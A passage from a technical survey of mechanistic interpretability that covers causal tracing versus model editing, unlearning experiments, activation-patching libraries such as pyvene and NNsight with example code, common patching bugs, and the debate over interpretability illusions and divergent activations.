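| Tracing Reversal | Raises whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Lowers "Spain" | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Raises "Spain" further | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
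| Fact Forcing | Raises "Spain" while the subject is noisy | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Hase and colleagues report that layer explains 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, although the twenty values they list average 61%. Adding the tracing results never raised this share by more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain was in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. The noisy input is the likely reason, since neither the target nor the direction of the change made much difference in the other problems. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose the layer.

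### What could explain the mismatch

Tracing might be wrong about where facts are. The previous section gave reasons to doubt it; for example, rephrasing a prompt can move the peak by several layers. A noisy measure of location would correlate weakly with anything. The zeroing experiment doesn't settle this, because it also intervenes on activations and could be wrong for the same reason. Nobody knows the true location of a fact in GPT-J, so this explanation remains possible.

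Tracing seems to identify the right general region. Park and Jo used MEMIT to insert 500 facts at a time into two masked diffusion models. Edits worked best at the last subject token, nearly as well at the first, and much worse at tokens after the subject. They worked across many layers and best in the early-to-middle ones, a range that overlapped with the site found by tracing but didn't match it. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing edits at different layers.

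Another explanation is that an edit can succeed by overriding the stored fact from an earlier or later layer, leaving the fact itself unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They add that this would be surprising, because reordering a transformer's layers damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. But ROME searches for a new $v_*$ at each layer, so it may find one that the following layers can use.

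Benz and colleagues give a possible example of overriding. GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and when they converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores, "South" became the top candidate at layer 42. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the country to Germany, "Germany" was the top candidate by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored country and left the rest of the recall process unchanged, the new answer should have become the top candidate at about the same layer as the old one. The gap of 18 layers is large, although this is only one fact.

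Edited models also respond to the wrong cues. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that models edited to give English as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Using negated prompts for the edit itself made little difference. The paper attributes this to editing creating a shortcut from the subject to the new answer that bypasses the rest of the sentence. A model that ignored "not" before the edit would behave the same way, so the example needs the original model's answer for comparison.

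Hase and colleagues prefer the explanation that the two methods measure different things. Tracing identifies where a run carries information about the fact, while editing identifies where a change of weights best controls the answer. Fact Forcing tests part of this explanation by using the same input, target and objective as tracing. If differences in these had been what mattered, matching them should have produced a strong relationship between tracing and editing results, but the relationship barely appeared. The remaining difference is that tracing changes activations for one run while editing changes weights permanently. Both methods could therefore be right, but in that case neither can confirm the other.

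### Random attention heads

The backward argument fails more clearly when edits at arbitrary sites work as well as edits at the supposed location. Wang and Veitch (2025) found such a case in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They started with an existing method for making a model more truthful, which uses probes to choose 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. They scored the model's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, on whether they were both truthful and informative. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked far better than editing 16 random heads, which often made no noticeable difference. This result alone suggests that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

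But the vectors came from the same activation statistics as the choice of heads, so they may have been poor vectors for the other heads. Wang and Veitch replaced them with edits trained to favour truthful answers over false ones. With these edits, both the 16 chosen heads and the same random heads that had looked useless before did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads.

They then tried 24 randomly selected heads one at a time. Five matched the full fine-tuning on their own, and none of these had a high probe accuracy. If truthfulness were located in one of the five, it would also have to be located in the other four.

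The single-head edits are not fully confined to one head. In each layer the trained change has the form $\langle a, o\rangle\, b$, where $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads. Wang and Veitch restrict $b$, the vector that the edit writes, to the selected head, but they leave $a$ free, so the strength of the edit can depend on every head in the layer. The result still shows that a truthfulness edit can work when written to any of many heads, so a successful edit at one head does not establish that truthfulness is located there. It is weaker evidence that truthfulness has no location at all. The probe-selected heads kept a small advantage when the model chose between fixed answers instead of writing its own.

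Truthfulness is also a broad disposition, unlike a single fact such as which city a landmark is in, but the same reasoning applies to facts. A successful edit at the proposed site is evidence that the knowledge is located there only if equally well-optimised edits at other sites work less well. A researcher who edits only the proposed site cannot make this comparison.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

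Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared editing sites and found that some worked better than others. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since fine-tuning the components it selects was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They attribute this to how tracing scores components, which is by their effect on the output. This favours the late components that extract an answer and put it into words. They instead identify the MLP layers that look up the fact and add it to the subject's representation.

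For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, the researchers used probes to identify the lookup layers as those where the athlete's sport quickly becomes decodable. For CounterFact, they first identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLP blocks that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give false answers, changing only the selected parts and keeping the number of trainable weights equal across most selection methods.

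All the methods could change the answer to the original prompt, so comparing them requires harder tests. Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sports they gave for 16 or 64 athletes, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup layers beat every other selection by more than 40% at producing the new answer. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits at traced sites, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

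The advantage was not universal, since most selections did about equally well when the edit had to reassign every athlete in a sport to golf. The relearning test was informative only for the smaller groups of athletes, because the CounterFact answers hardly came back under any method. Guo and colleagues also report that probes could still recover the old sport from the early layers of models edited at traced sites, but less so after lookup edits. For the athletes, this evidence is partly circular, because probes had been used to select the lookup layers.

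The multiple-choice and relearning results do not have that problem, and the controls included randomly chosen MLP blocks. These results support the claim that the lookup layers are a better place to edit. It is less certain that the weights there store the athlete's sport. An edit early enough to change the subject's representation would affect every later route to the answer, so it would be robust even if a later layer held the fact.

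A more recent result in favour of tracing comes from editing rules. Wang and colleagues had traced formulas and verbal descriptions to early layers and numerical examples to middle ones, and they placed their edits accordingly. In Qwen2-7B, their method scored 87.6% on understanding the edited rule in all its forms, compared with 19.6% for MEMIT. Most of that gain did not depend on location, since a version that edited all three forms in the usual fixed range of layers scored 82.5%. Moving the separate edits to the traced layers raised the score to 84.9%, and using a shared update for formulas and descriptions raised it to 87.6%.

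Location mattered more when the model had to apply the rule to numbers, where the same move raised the score from 50.6% to 63.9%. In LLaMA-3-8B, the corresponding gain was about 5 points. Using separate ranges might help regardless of where they are, because the updates would interfere less with one another. Swapping the two ranges would test whether the traced assignment is the right one.

### Unlearning when the location is known

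Researchers have applied the same reasoning to unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. If the knowledge sits in certain weights, changing only those should remove it with the least damage elsewhere. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this in controlled experiments and found that effective unlearning does not depend on one particular set of weights. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified parameter vectors that encode specific concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely alter these vectors and mostly suppress the knowledge while the model runs. Ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

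Researchers in these studies still have to infer where the knowledge is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this by choosing the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all the weights, which kept the models' general abilities intact. They then used existing methods to try to remove what the models had learned about three of the groups.

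Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the set that stores the information shows more sign of the edit than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Judged by the model's answers, SimNPO, the strongest existing method, removed email addresses from the smaller model almost as well as an "oracle" that could change only the correct weights. Its precision was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle. SimNPO's changes were almost unrelated to where the addresses were stored, so it would have been wrong to infer their location from the edit's success.

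The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models briefly on other people's details and then asked for the deleted addresses again, up to 200 times per person. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses. This fits the relearning result of Guo and colleagues, and suggests that durability is a better sign of a well-placed edit than a changed answer. But durability is only loosely linked to location. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for numerical details such as phone numbers, and the two methods used different training objectives, so they differed in more than location. Knowledge confined to a random scatter of weights may also behave differently from knowledge that ordinary training has spread through a network.

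How much an edit damages other knowledge also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while holding the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms, models lost less of what they were supposed to keep when their representations were more disentangled, meaning that the knowledge to remove shared less structure with the rest. An edit that leaves neighbouring facts intact may therefore do so because the model represents them separately from the edited fact, and not because of the site the researcher chose.

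## Software for static and trainable interventions

All the experiments described so far depend on software that reads and overwrites activations while a model runs. A mistake in that software can change a published result, as the swapped token positions in CausalGym's code did.

### How a hook changes an activation

Most researchers run open models in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. A PyTorch model consists of nested modules, such as a layer and the attention part and MLP block inside it. A researcher can attach a function, known as a hook, to any module, and PyTorch runs the function every time the model calls that module. An interchange intervention works as follows:

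1. On the source input, a "getter" hook saves the module's output.
2. On the base input, a "setter" hook replaces the same module's output with the saved value.
3. The next module receives the new value, and the forward pass (the computation from input to output) continues from there.

The weights stay the same throughout, and removing the hooks gives back the original model.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in the MLP block of layer 16 to 10 at the last token changes the model's output from "truth" to "lie". Llama's MLP blocks have three matrices instead of the usual two, and these neurons are part of the input to the last one. A hook can change them only because Llama's code makes that matrix a separate module, and it could not if the code did all the block's multiplications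 inside one module.

### pyvene's configurations

With plain hooks, the experiment exists only as code scattered through a script. In pyvene, it is a configuration, a short Python dictionary that names a layer, a component and a type of intervention. The library turns the configuration into getters and setters. The following example tests whether GPT-2 small carries the adjective in "The opposite of hot is" at layer 6:

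```python
import pyvene as pv
_, tok, gpt2 = pv.create_gpt2()

site = {"layer": 6, "component": "block_output"}
swap = {**site, "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention}
model = pv.IntervenableModel(swap, model=gpt2)

hot = tok("The opposite of hot is", return_tensors="pt")
big = tok("The opposite of big is", return_tensors="pt")
_, patched = model(hot, [big], {"sources->base": 3})
```

In pyvene, "block output" means the residual stream after a layer, and "vanilla" means a plain interchange. The 3 in the last line is the position of the adjective, counting from 0. If the site carries the adjective, the patched model should favour "small" over "cold". An optional list of dimensions restricts the swap to part of the vector.

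The other static types need only a different class name:

```python
zero    = {**site, "intervention_type": pv.ZeroIntervention}
add     = {**site, "intervention_type": pv.AdditionIntervention}
collect = {**site, "intervention_type": pv.CollectIntervention}
noise   = {"layer": 0, "component": "block_input",
           "intervention_type": pv.NoiseIntervention}
```

One intervention sets the activation to zero. Another adds a vector that the researcher supplies, which people use to steer a model towards a topic or tone. A third saves the activation without changing it, for instance to train a probe. Researchers can combine it with other interventions, such as swapping a value at layer 8 and saving the resulting activation at layer 10. A fourth adds random noise, here to the token embeddings, as causal tracing requires.

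### Training an intervention while the model stays frozen

Three further types contain parameters that pyvene fits to data:

```python
rotated   = {**site, "intervention_type": pv.RotatedSpaceIntervention}
low_rank  = {**site, "low_rank_dimension": 1,
             "intervention_type": pv.LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention}
boundless = {**site,
             "intervention_type": pv.BoundlessRotatedSpaceIntervention}
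```

The first is DAS with a full rotation matrix, the second learns only the directions it swaps, and the third is Boundless DAS. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a full rotation matrix has 589,824 entries, while a single direction has 768.

To train the single direction on the example above, the researcher runs the swap and computes a loss that is low when the model answers "small". If $R$ stands for the learned directions and $h'$ for the patched activation, the chain rule gives

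$$\frac{\partial \mathrm{loss}}{\partial R} = \frac{\partial \mathrm{loss}}{\partial h'}\cdot\frac{\partial h'}{\partial R}$$

PyTorch computes the first factor by working backwards from the output through the layers after the site. This uses those layers' weights but does not change them, because the optimiser updates only $R$. The layers before the site need no gradients. One extra command makes the model's own weights trainable too, which allows interchange intervention training (see the section on networks whose mechanism is known).

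*Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), the library's tutorial, describes a trained intervention with low loss as a "causal grab" on the model. Wu adds that the representation the intervention finds is not the original one, because training produced it.

A saved configuration includes any trained parameters, so other researchers can download an intervention and apply it to their own copy of the model. Wu's example adds fixed vectors to the attention outputs of Llama-2-7B-chat to make its answers more truthful. The download is about 0.14 megabytes, while the model is roughly 13 gigabytes. The configuration doesn't include the source prompts, so repeating an interchange experiment also requires the dataset. Researchers who write interventions as custom functions instead of using pyvene's built-in types may not be able to save and reload them.

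### Parallel and serial interventions

Testing some hypotheses requires values from two sources. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is" as the sources. The first source contains "language" and the second contains "Italy", so together they provide both parts of a question about the language of Italy.

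In parallel mode, pyvene copies the residual stream after layer 3 at "language" from one source and at "Italy" from the other into the base run, overwriting the states at "capital" and "Spain". In serial mode, pyvene first copies the value for "language" into the run on "The capital of Italy is", then copies the state at "is" after layer 10 of that altered run into the base run.

GPT-2 assigns "Italian" a probability of 3.4% in parallel mode and 3.6% in serial mode, ranking it fourth each time behind "the", "a" and "not". This demonstrates the software, but it would need more comparisons to count as evidence about GPT-2. Wu's tutorial gives no figures for the unpatched prompts or for either copy alone, so it's unclear how much each copy contributed. The second serial step was also likely to work whatever happened before it, because after layer 10 the state at the final position has only one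 more layer to pass through (pyvene numbers GPT-2 small's 12 layers from 0 to 11).

### Modules that run more than once

Recurrent networks call the same module at every step of a sequence, so a plain hook on that module acts at every step. An attempt to change only step 3 of a ten-step sequence changes all ten. pyvene gives each hook a counter so that it acts only at the chosen step. It can also copy a value between steps, such as from step 6 of the source to step 3 of the base. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage over all earlier libraries, although a researcher could add a similar counter to a hand-written hook.

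A transformer has the same problem when it generates text, because it processes the whole prompt in one pass and then calls every layer again for each new token. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) used plain hooks to patch Qwen3 models that generated up to 4,096 tokens per answer. The hooks changed only the pass over the prompt. Otherwise, they would have written the saved prompt activations onto every generated token.

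### Causal tracing in about 20 lines

Wu and colleagues used noise and vanilla interventions to repeat the causal tracing of "The Space Needle is in downtown" in GPT-2 XL. The main experiment took about 20 lines of code. The script corrupts the first four tokens, restores the clean value at one site and records the probability of "Seattle". It repeats this for all 1,008 sites (3 components × 48 layers × 7 token positions). The heat maps show the same early and late sites as the original figure. Because they cover one prompt rather than the average over 1,000 facts, the result confirms that the software works but adds little to the evidence about where models recall facts.

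For MLP and attention outputs, the script restores ten layers at once, from five before the named layer to four after it. Meng and colleagues describe a window from four before to five after, so the same layer label can refer to windows offset by one layer. The script also cuts the window short near either end of the model. At layer 0, it restores only five layers, so effects there are hard to compare with those in the middle layers.

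Each of the ten layers also receives the clean prompt as a separate source. pyvene can group interventions that share a source, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supporting complex schemes makes the library less computationally efficient.

### Other libraries

The main alternatives differ in what a researcher has to specify:

| Library | Basic object | Models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyvene | A configuration that researchers can save and share | PyTorch models, including recurrent ones | Speed on large models |
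| TransformerLens | A set of hook points with the same names in every model | More than 9,000, in over 50 families | Someone must write an adapter for each architecture |
| NNsight | Python code that runs in step with the model | Any PyTorch model | Component names differ between models |
| graphpatch | A node in a graph of the model's operations | PyTorch models that it can convert to such a graph | The conversion comes before any experiment |

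graphpatch is the most direct answer to the limits of hooks. Because its graph contains individual operations, a researcher can patch a number that no module takes in or returns.

TransformerLens, created by Neel Nanda, originally reimplemented every model it supported. The same experiment code worked on all of them, but adding each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the developer's version could introduce a bug. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new design in April 2026. The library now wraps the model's version on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and an adapter translates its component names. At release, the new design had no settled way to split a model across several GPUs.

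NNsight also uses the original Hugging Face model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues represent an experiment as an intervention graph, in which getters pass values from the model's computation to the experiment's and setters pass the results back. The graph can't contain a loop, so a change can't depend on a value that the model computes later. Version 0.6.2 runs the researcher's code alongside the model and pauses the code whenever it reaches a value that the model hasn't yet computed. As NDIF's *nnsight* explains, the code must therefore access values in the order the model computes them. Accessing layer 5 before layer 2 fails because the model has already passed layer 2.

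Because NNsight separates the experiment from the model, it can run experiments remotely. Adding `remote=True` sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that keeps large models loaded and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the service for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which most university groups cannot run themselves. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Remote access helps only with models the service hosts. pyvene can also run on top of NNsight, but Wu's tutorial describes this support as very limited and its remote option as unfinished.

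Newer tools are much faster at reading activations from very large models. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) describes a plugin for vLLM, a program that runs language models efficiently. In its benchmark, OPT-30B wrote 1,000 answers while each tool saved the activations of one layer. The plugin was 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face code, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's own vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. However, the developers ran the benchmark on the cluster for which they had optimised the plugin, and a newer version of NNsight matched it on a single GPU. The plugin also works only on the residual stream. It may speed up most interchange interventions less, because they need one pass per prompt and no long answers.

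All three of the larger projects appear to be in use. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* lists changes to NNsight in May 2026. pyvene is at version 0.1.8, and its package page, Stanford NLP's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, describes it as under active development. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a code repository from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses pyvene to run its interventions and adds tools for writing the high-level model and for comparing DAS with whole-state patching and three other methods. KnowledgeDebugger, discussed in the section on causal tracing, has a graphical interface for people who would rather not write code.

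### Errors that spoil a test

Token positions are easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues call "language" the second token of "The language of Spain is" in one example and, counting from 0, the first in the next. Some tokenizers, including Llama's, also put a special token at the start, which shifts every word by one position. If the other prompt has a longer name in place of "Spain", the tokenizer may split it into several tokens. The position of "Spain" then holds only the first piece of that name, and "is" no longer lines up between the two prompts.

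Padding can also change which token an intervention affects. To process prompts of different lengths together, software adds dummy tokens to the shorter ones. Adding two before "The opposite of hot is" moves "hot" from position 3 to position 5. If the dummy tokens are added at the end, a patch at "the last position" changes one of them instead of "is".

Component names can be misleading even in official examples. Wu's tutorial adds support for T5 by defining a component named "attention input", but attaches the hook to the attention module's output. An experiment with this component would run without an error and patch the wrong activation. If a pyvene configuration omits the layer, the library uses layer 0, also without an error.

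A software update can silently change which activations an intervention edits. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library changed the output of Qwen and Llama layers from a tuple to a single array, which caused silent bugs in many experiments. For example, suppose a line of code sets `output[0][:, -1]` to zero. When the output is a tuple, `output[0]` is the full array of activations, so the line erases the last token's vector in every prompt. After the update, `output[0]` contains only the first prompt's activations, so the line erases the last coordinate of every token's vector in that prompt. The nnterp library, which adds uniform component names to NNsight, detected the change on the first day because it tests each model on loading.

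The new design of TransformerLens carries a similar risk. By default, the old version merged part of the normalisation step into the neighbouring weights and subtracted averages from other weights, which changed the model's internal activations but not its predictions. The migration guide warns that the new version keeps the original weights, so a direction learned with the old default may not fit activations from the new version. A compatibility setting restores the old processing.

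In recent models, several attention heads often share the same keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head attends to and what it copies. Patching a shared vector to intervene on one head therefore also changes the other heads that use it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each head's output before the model combines the heads.

Three patches with known results catch many of these mistakes:

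- Use the base as its own source. The output should not change, apart from rounding. If it does, the positions probably don't match or the setter is altering something else.
- Copy the residual stream at the final position after the last layer. The output must be the source's. This catches a hook that never runs, which would pass the first test.
- With prompts that differ in one token, copy that token's vector before the first layer. The output must again be the source's, which confirms the position of the token.

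These checks show only that the code performs the intended swap. To test whether an effect depended on the patch's content, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* also patched in activations from prompts that followed the same rule with different random tokens. As a second control, it patched an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. It attributed an effect to the circuit only if it was larger than the effects of both controls.

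## Whether a successful intervention uses the model's own mechanism

A correctly coded intervention that produces the predicted output supports an explanation only if we also assume that when patching a direction changes the output as predicted, the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs. This assumption can be false. A patch can change the output only if the two inputs differ along the direction and a later layer uses it, but the difference can come from one component of the direction and the effect on the output from another.

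### Two idle units that imitate a working one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network computes $y$ from the third unit, which holds the input. The first unit also holds the input but is disconnected, because $y$ does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input, although changing it would change $y$.

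Take $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source. Patching $h_3$ gives the output 5, as it should, and patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1. Now patch the direction halfway between the two idle units, $d = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$:

1. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source, so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The component of this difference along $d$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying $d$ by it gives (2, 2, 0).
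3. Adding that to the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output matches the source's, although $h_3$ still holds the base's value. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs. The patch added half of that difference to the dormant unit, whose weight of 2 cancelled the halving. The same happens for every base and source, so this direction has an IIA of 100%, just like $h_3$.

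MLP blocks have many dimensions available for such directions. In GPT-2 small, a block computes 3,072 hidden activations and its second matrix reduces them to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues argue that an imitation should exist in almost any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the information they exchange, so its hidden activations vary with it, including in the disconnected dimensions. The block can also write in the direction that the later component reads, even if it never does so on ordinary inputs. What the block learned in training hardly matters, since Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the weights of one block in GPT-2 with random numbers.

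### Name position in GPT-2

The block is the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the task is the two-name one from the first section. The text mentions Mary and John, then begins to say who John gave something to, and the model should supply "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the final position about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name. The MLP block lies between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing to the task.

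Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this block's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final position. The source sentence had the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model give the wrong name. They tested on names and sentence templates not used in training.

| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed |
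|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The middle column gives the average share of the model's log odds for the right name that the patch removes. A value above 100% means that the patched model on average prefers the wrong name. In the last row, "disconnected" means the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read, since nothing in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component.

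Patching the whole MLP block slightly strengthens the right answer, while patching one direction in it removes almost half of the model's preference. Most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, whereas the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect under the same test. Patching the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, but this is due to the training objective (see the section on distributed alignment search). The direction also passes tests that don't depend on the final output. The earlier heads write to it, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which no computation at that position can bypass, and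 checking separately which components write to a learned direction and which read from it.

They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole block instead.

Hase and colleagues observed that ROME edits succeed at layers that causal tracing does not identify. A ROME edit, like a one-direction patch, adds some multiple of a fixed vector to a block's output. Makelov and colleagues constructed one-direction interventions on the hidden activations that approximate ROME edits, closely so in layers 20 to 35. Without their disconnected parts, these interventions had rewrite scores below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a block that never stored the fact, which may explain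 why editing succeeds at layers that causal tracing does not identify.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations fail the same test. Activations vary with the input in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and there is no reason to expect those directions to exclude the dimensions that later weights discard. A direction that the network does use will therefore usually have a disconnected part too.

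Their example is the working unit of the three-unit network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In the example above, patching with the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This is only 20% of the unit's full effect, so by this test the unit counts as an illusion.

That figure depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching the subspace that the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1, and the output is then 5. According to the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The test still fails with rescaling, because the imitation direction then also gives 5. Without rescaling, the imitation keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the real unit. Neither form of the test can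 tell the two apart, so the objection holds for the toy network even though the calculation behind it is fragile. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where the MLP block has 768 outputs instead of one and removing the disconnected part gave very different results at the two sites.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from language models. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as finding nothing. They note that the log odds can halve without changing behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. GPT-2's preference in this task is much stronger, though, at about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of the log odds would reduce it to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since three such components together would change the answer.

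The criticism of the factual experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. An algorithm that always returns the source's answer would fit this data perfectly, so a direction's success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts.

The two groups nevertheless agree on where GPT-2 keeps the position of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search with DAS, the IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP activations. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, is also an author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

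The remaining disagreement is about interpretation, and the three-unit network shows why it is hard to settle. One can describe its hidden layer in terms of $h_3$, the imitation direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and a third direction, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. These contribute $x$, $x$ and $-x$ to the output, which sum to $x$. In this description, the imitation direction carries the input on every run, and the third direction cancels its contribution. Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions legitimate. Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP block could contain two signals that cancel, but they doubt that this would happen in every block between two communicating components. They also point out that the imitation direction exists even when the block's weights are random.

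### Activations that no input produces

Ordinary inputs only produce states of the form $(x, 0, x)$ in the three-unit network, so they never produce the patched state $(3, 2, 1)$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines this problem in general and calls an activation divergent if it lies outside the range of states that natural inputs produce.

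Divergence is difficult to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. A swap that takes the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The paper proves that, with enough swaps, the same happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinates being swapped. It also measures divergence in three common methods: Boundless DAS, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and adding the average difference between two classes of input. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

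Much of this may be harmless. A change that lies entirely in dimensions that the next matrix discards doesn't affect the rest of the computation. Similarly, if later layers depend only on whether a value is positive, a swap can combine a value of 1 with other activations that normally accompany a value of 4 without changing the network's behaviour.

The harmful case involves a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. In the paper's example, four activations feed three units:

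$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if any of the units is above zero. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates $u_2$. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. No natural input activates $u_3$.

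The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 0 and $u_3$ is 0.5. The network now answers "A", as intended, but through a unit that has no part in recognising A. Adding the same vector to the other class B state activates $u_1$, a unit that natural inputs also activate. An intervention can therefore succeed on two inputs but use the model's own mechanism on only one of them.

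An activated pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes, so a test that keeps the context fixed can miss it. The paper extends the network with a third answer, "C", and an extra context signal. When the signal is 0.8, the network gives the same answers as before for ordinary inputs, but it answers "C" for the first patched state because $u_3$ adds to the evidence for "C".

To reduce divergence, the paper adds a term to the DAS objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the high-level variables. In the Alpaca price task, a small weight on this term brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, the term also produced alignments that transferred better to classes held out from training. But a patch that stays closer to natural activations can still use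 hidden pathways, and the paper offers no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. It also stresses that whether divergence matters depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is only that a direction can control the output, it doesn't matter which pathway the patch uses.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism, so a method for detecting them can't be checked. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and activates only if the sum exceeds a threshold, set just above the largest value produced by any prompt in their benchmark. The unit therefore outputs exactly zero on all those prompts and the model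 behaves as before, but an intervention can push the sum over the threshold.

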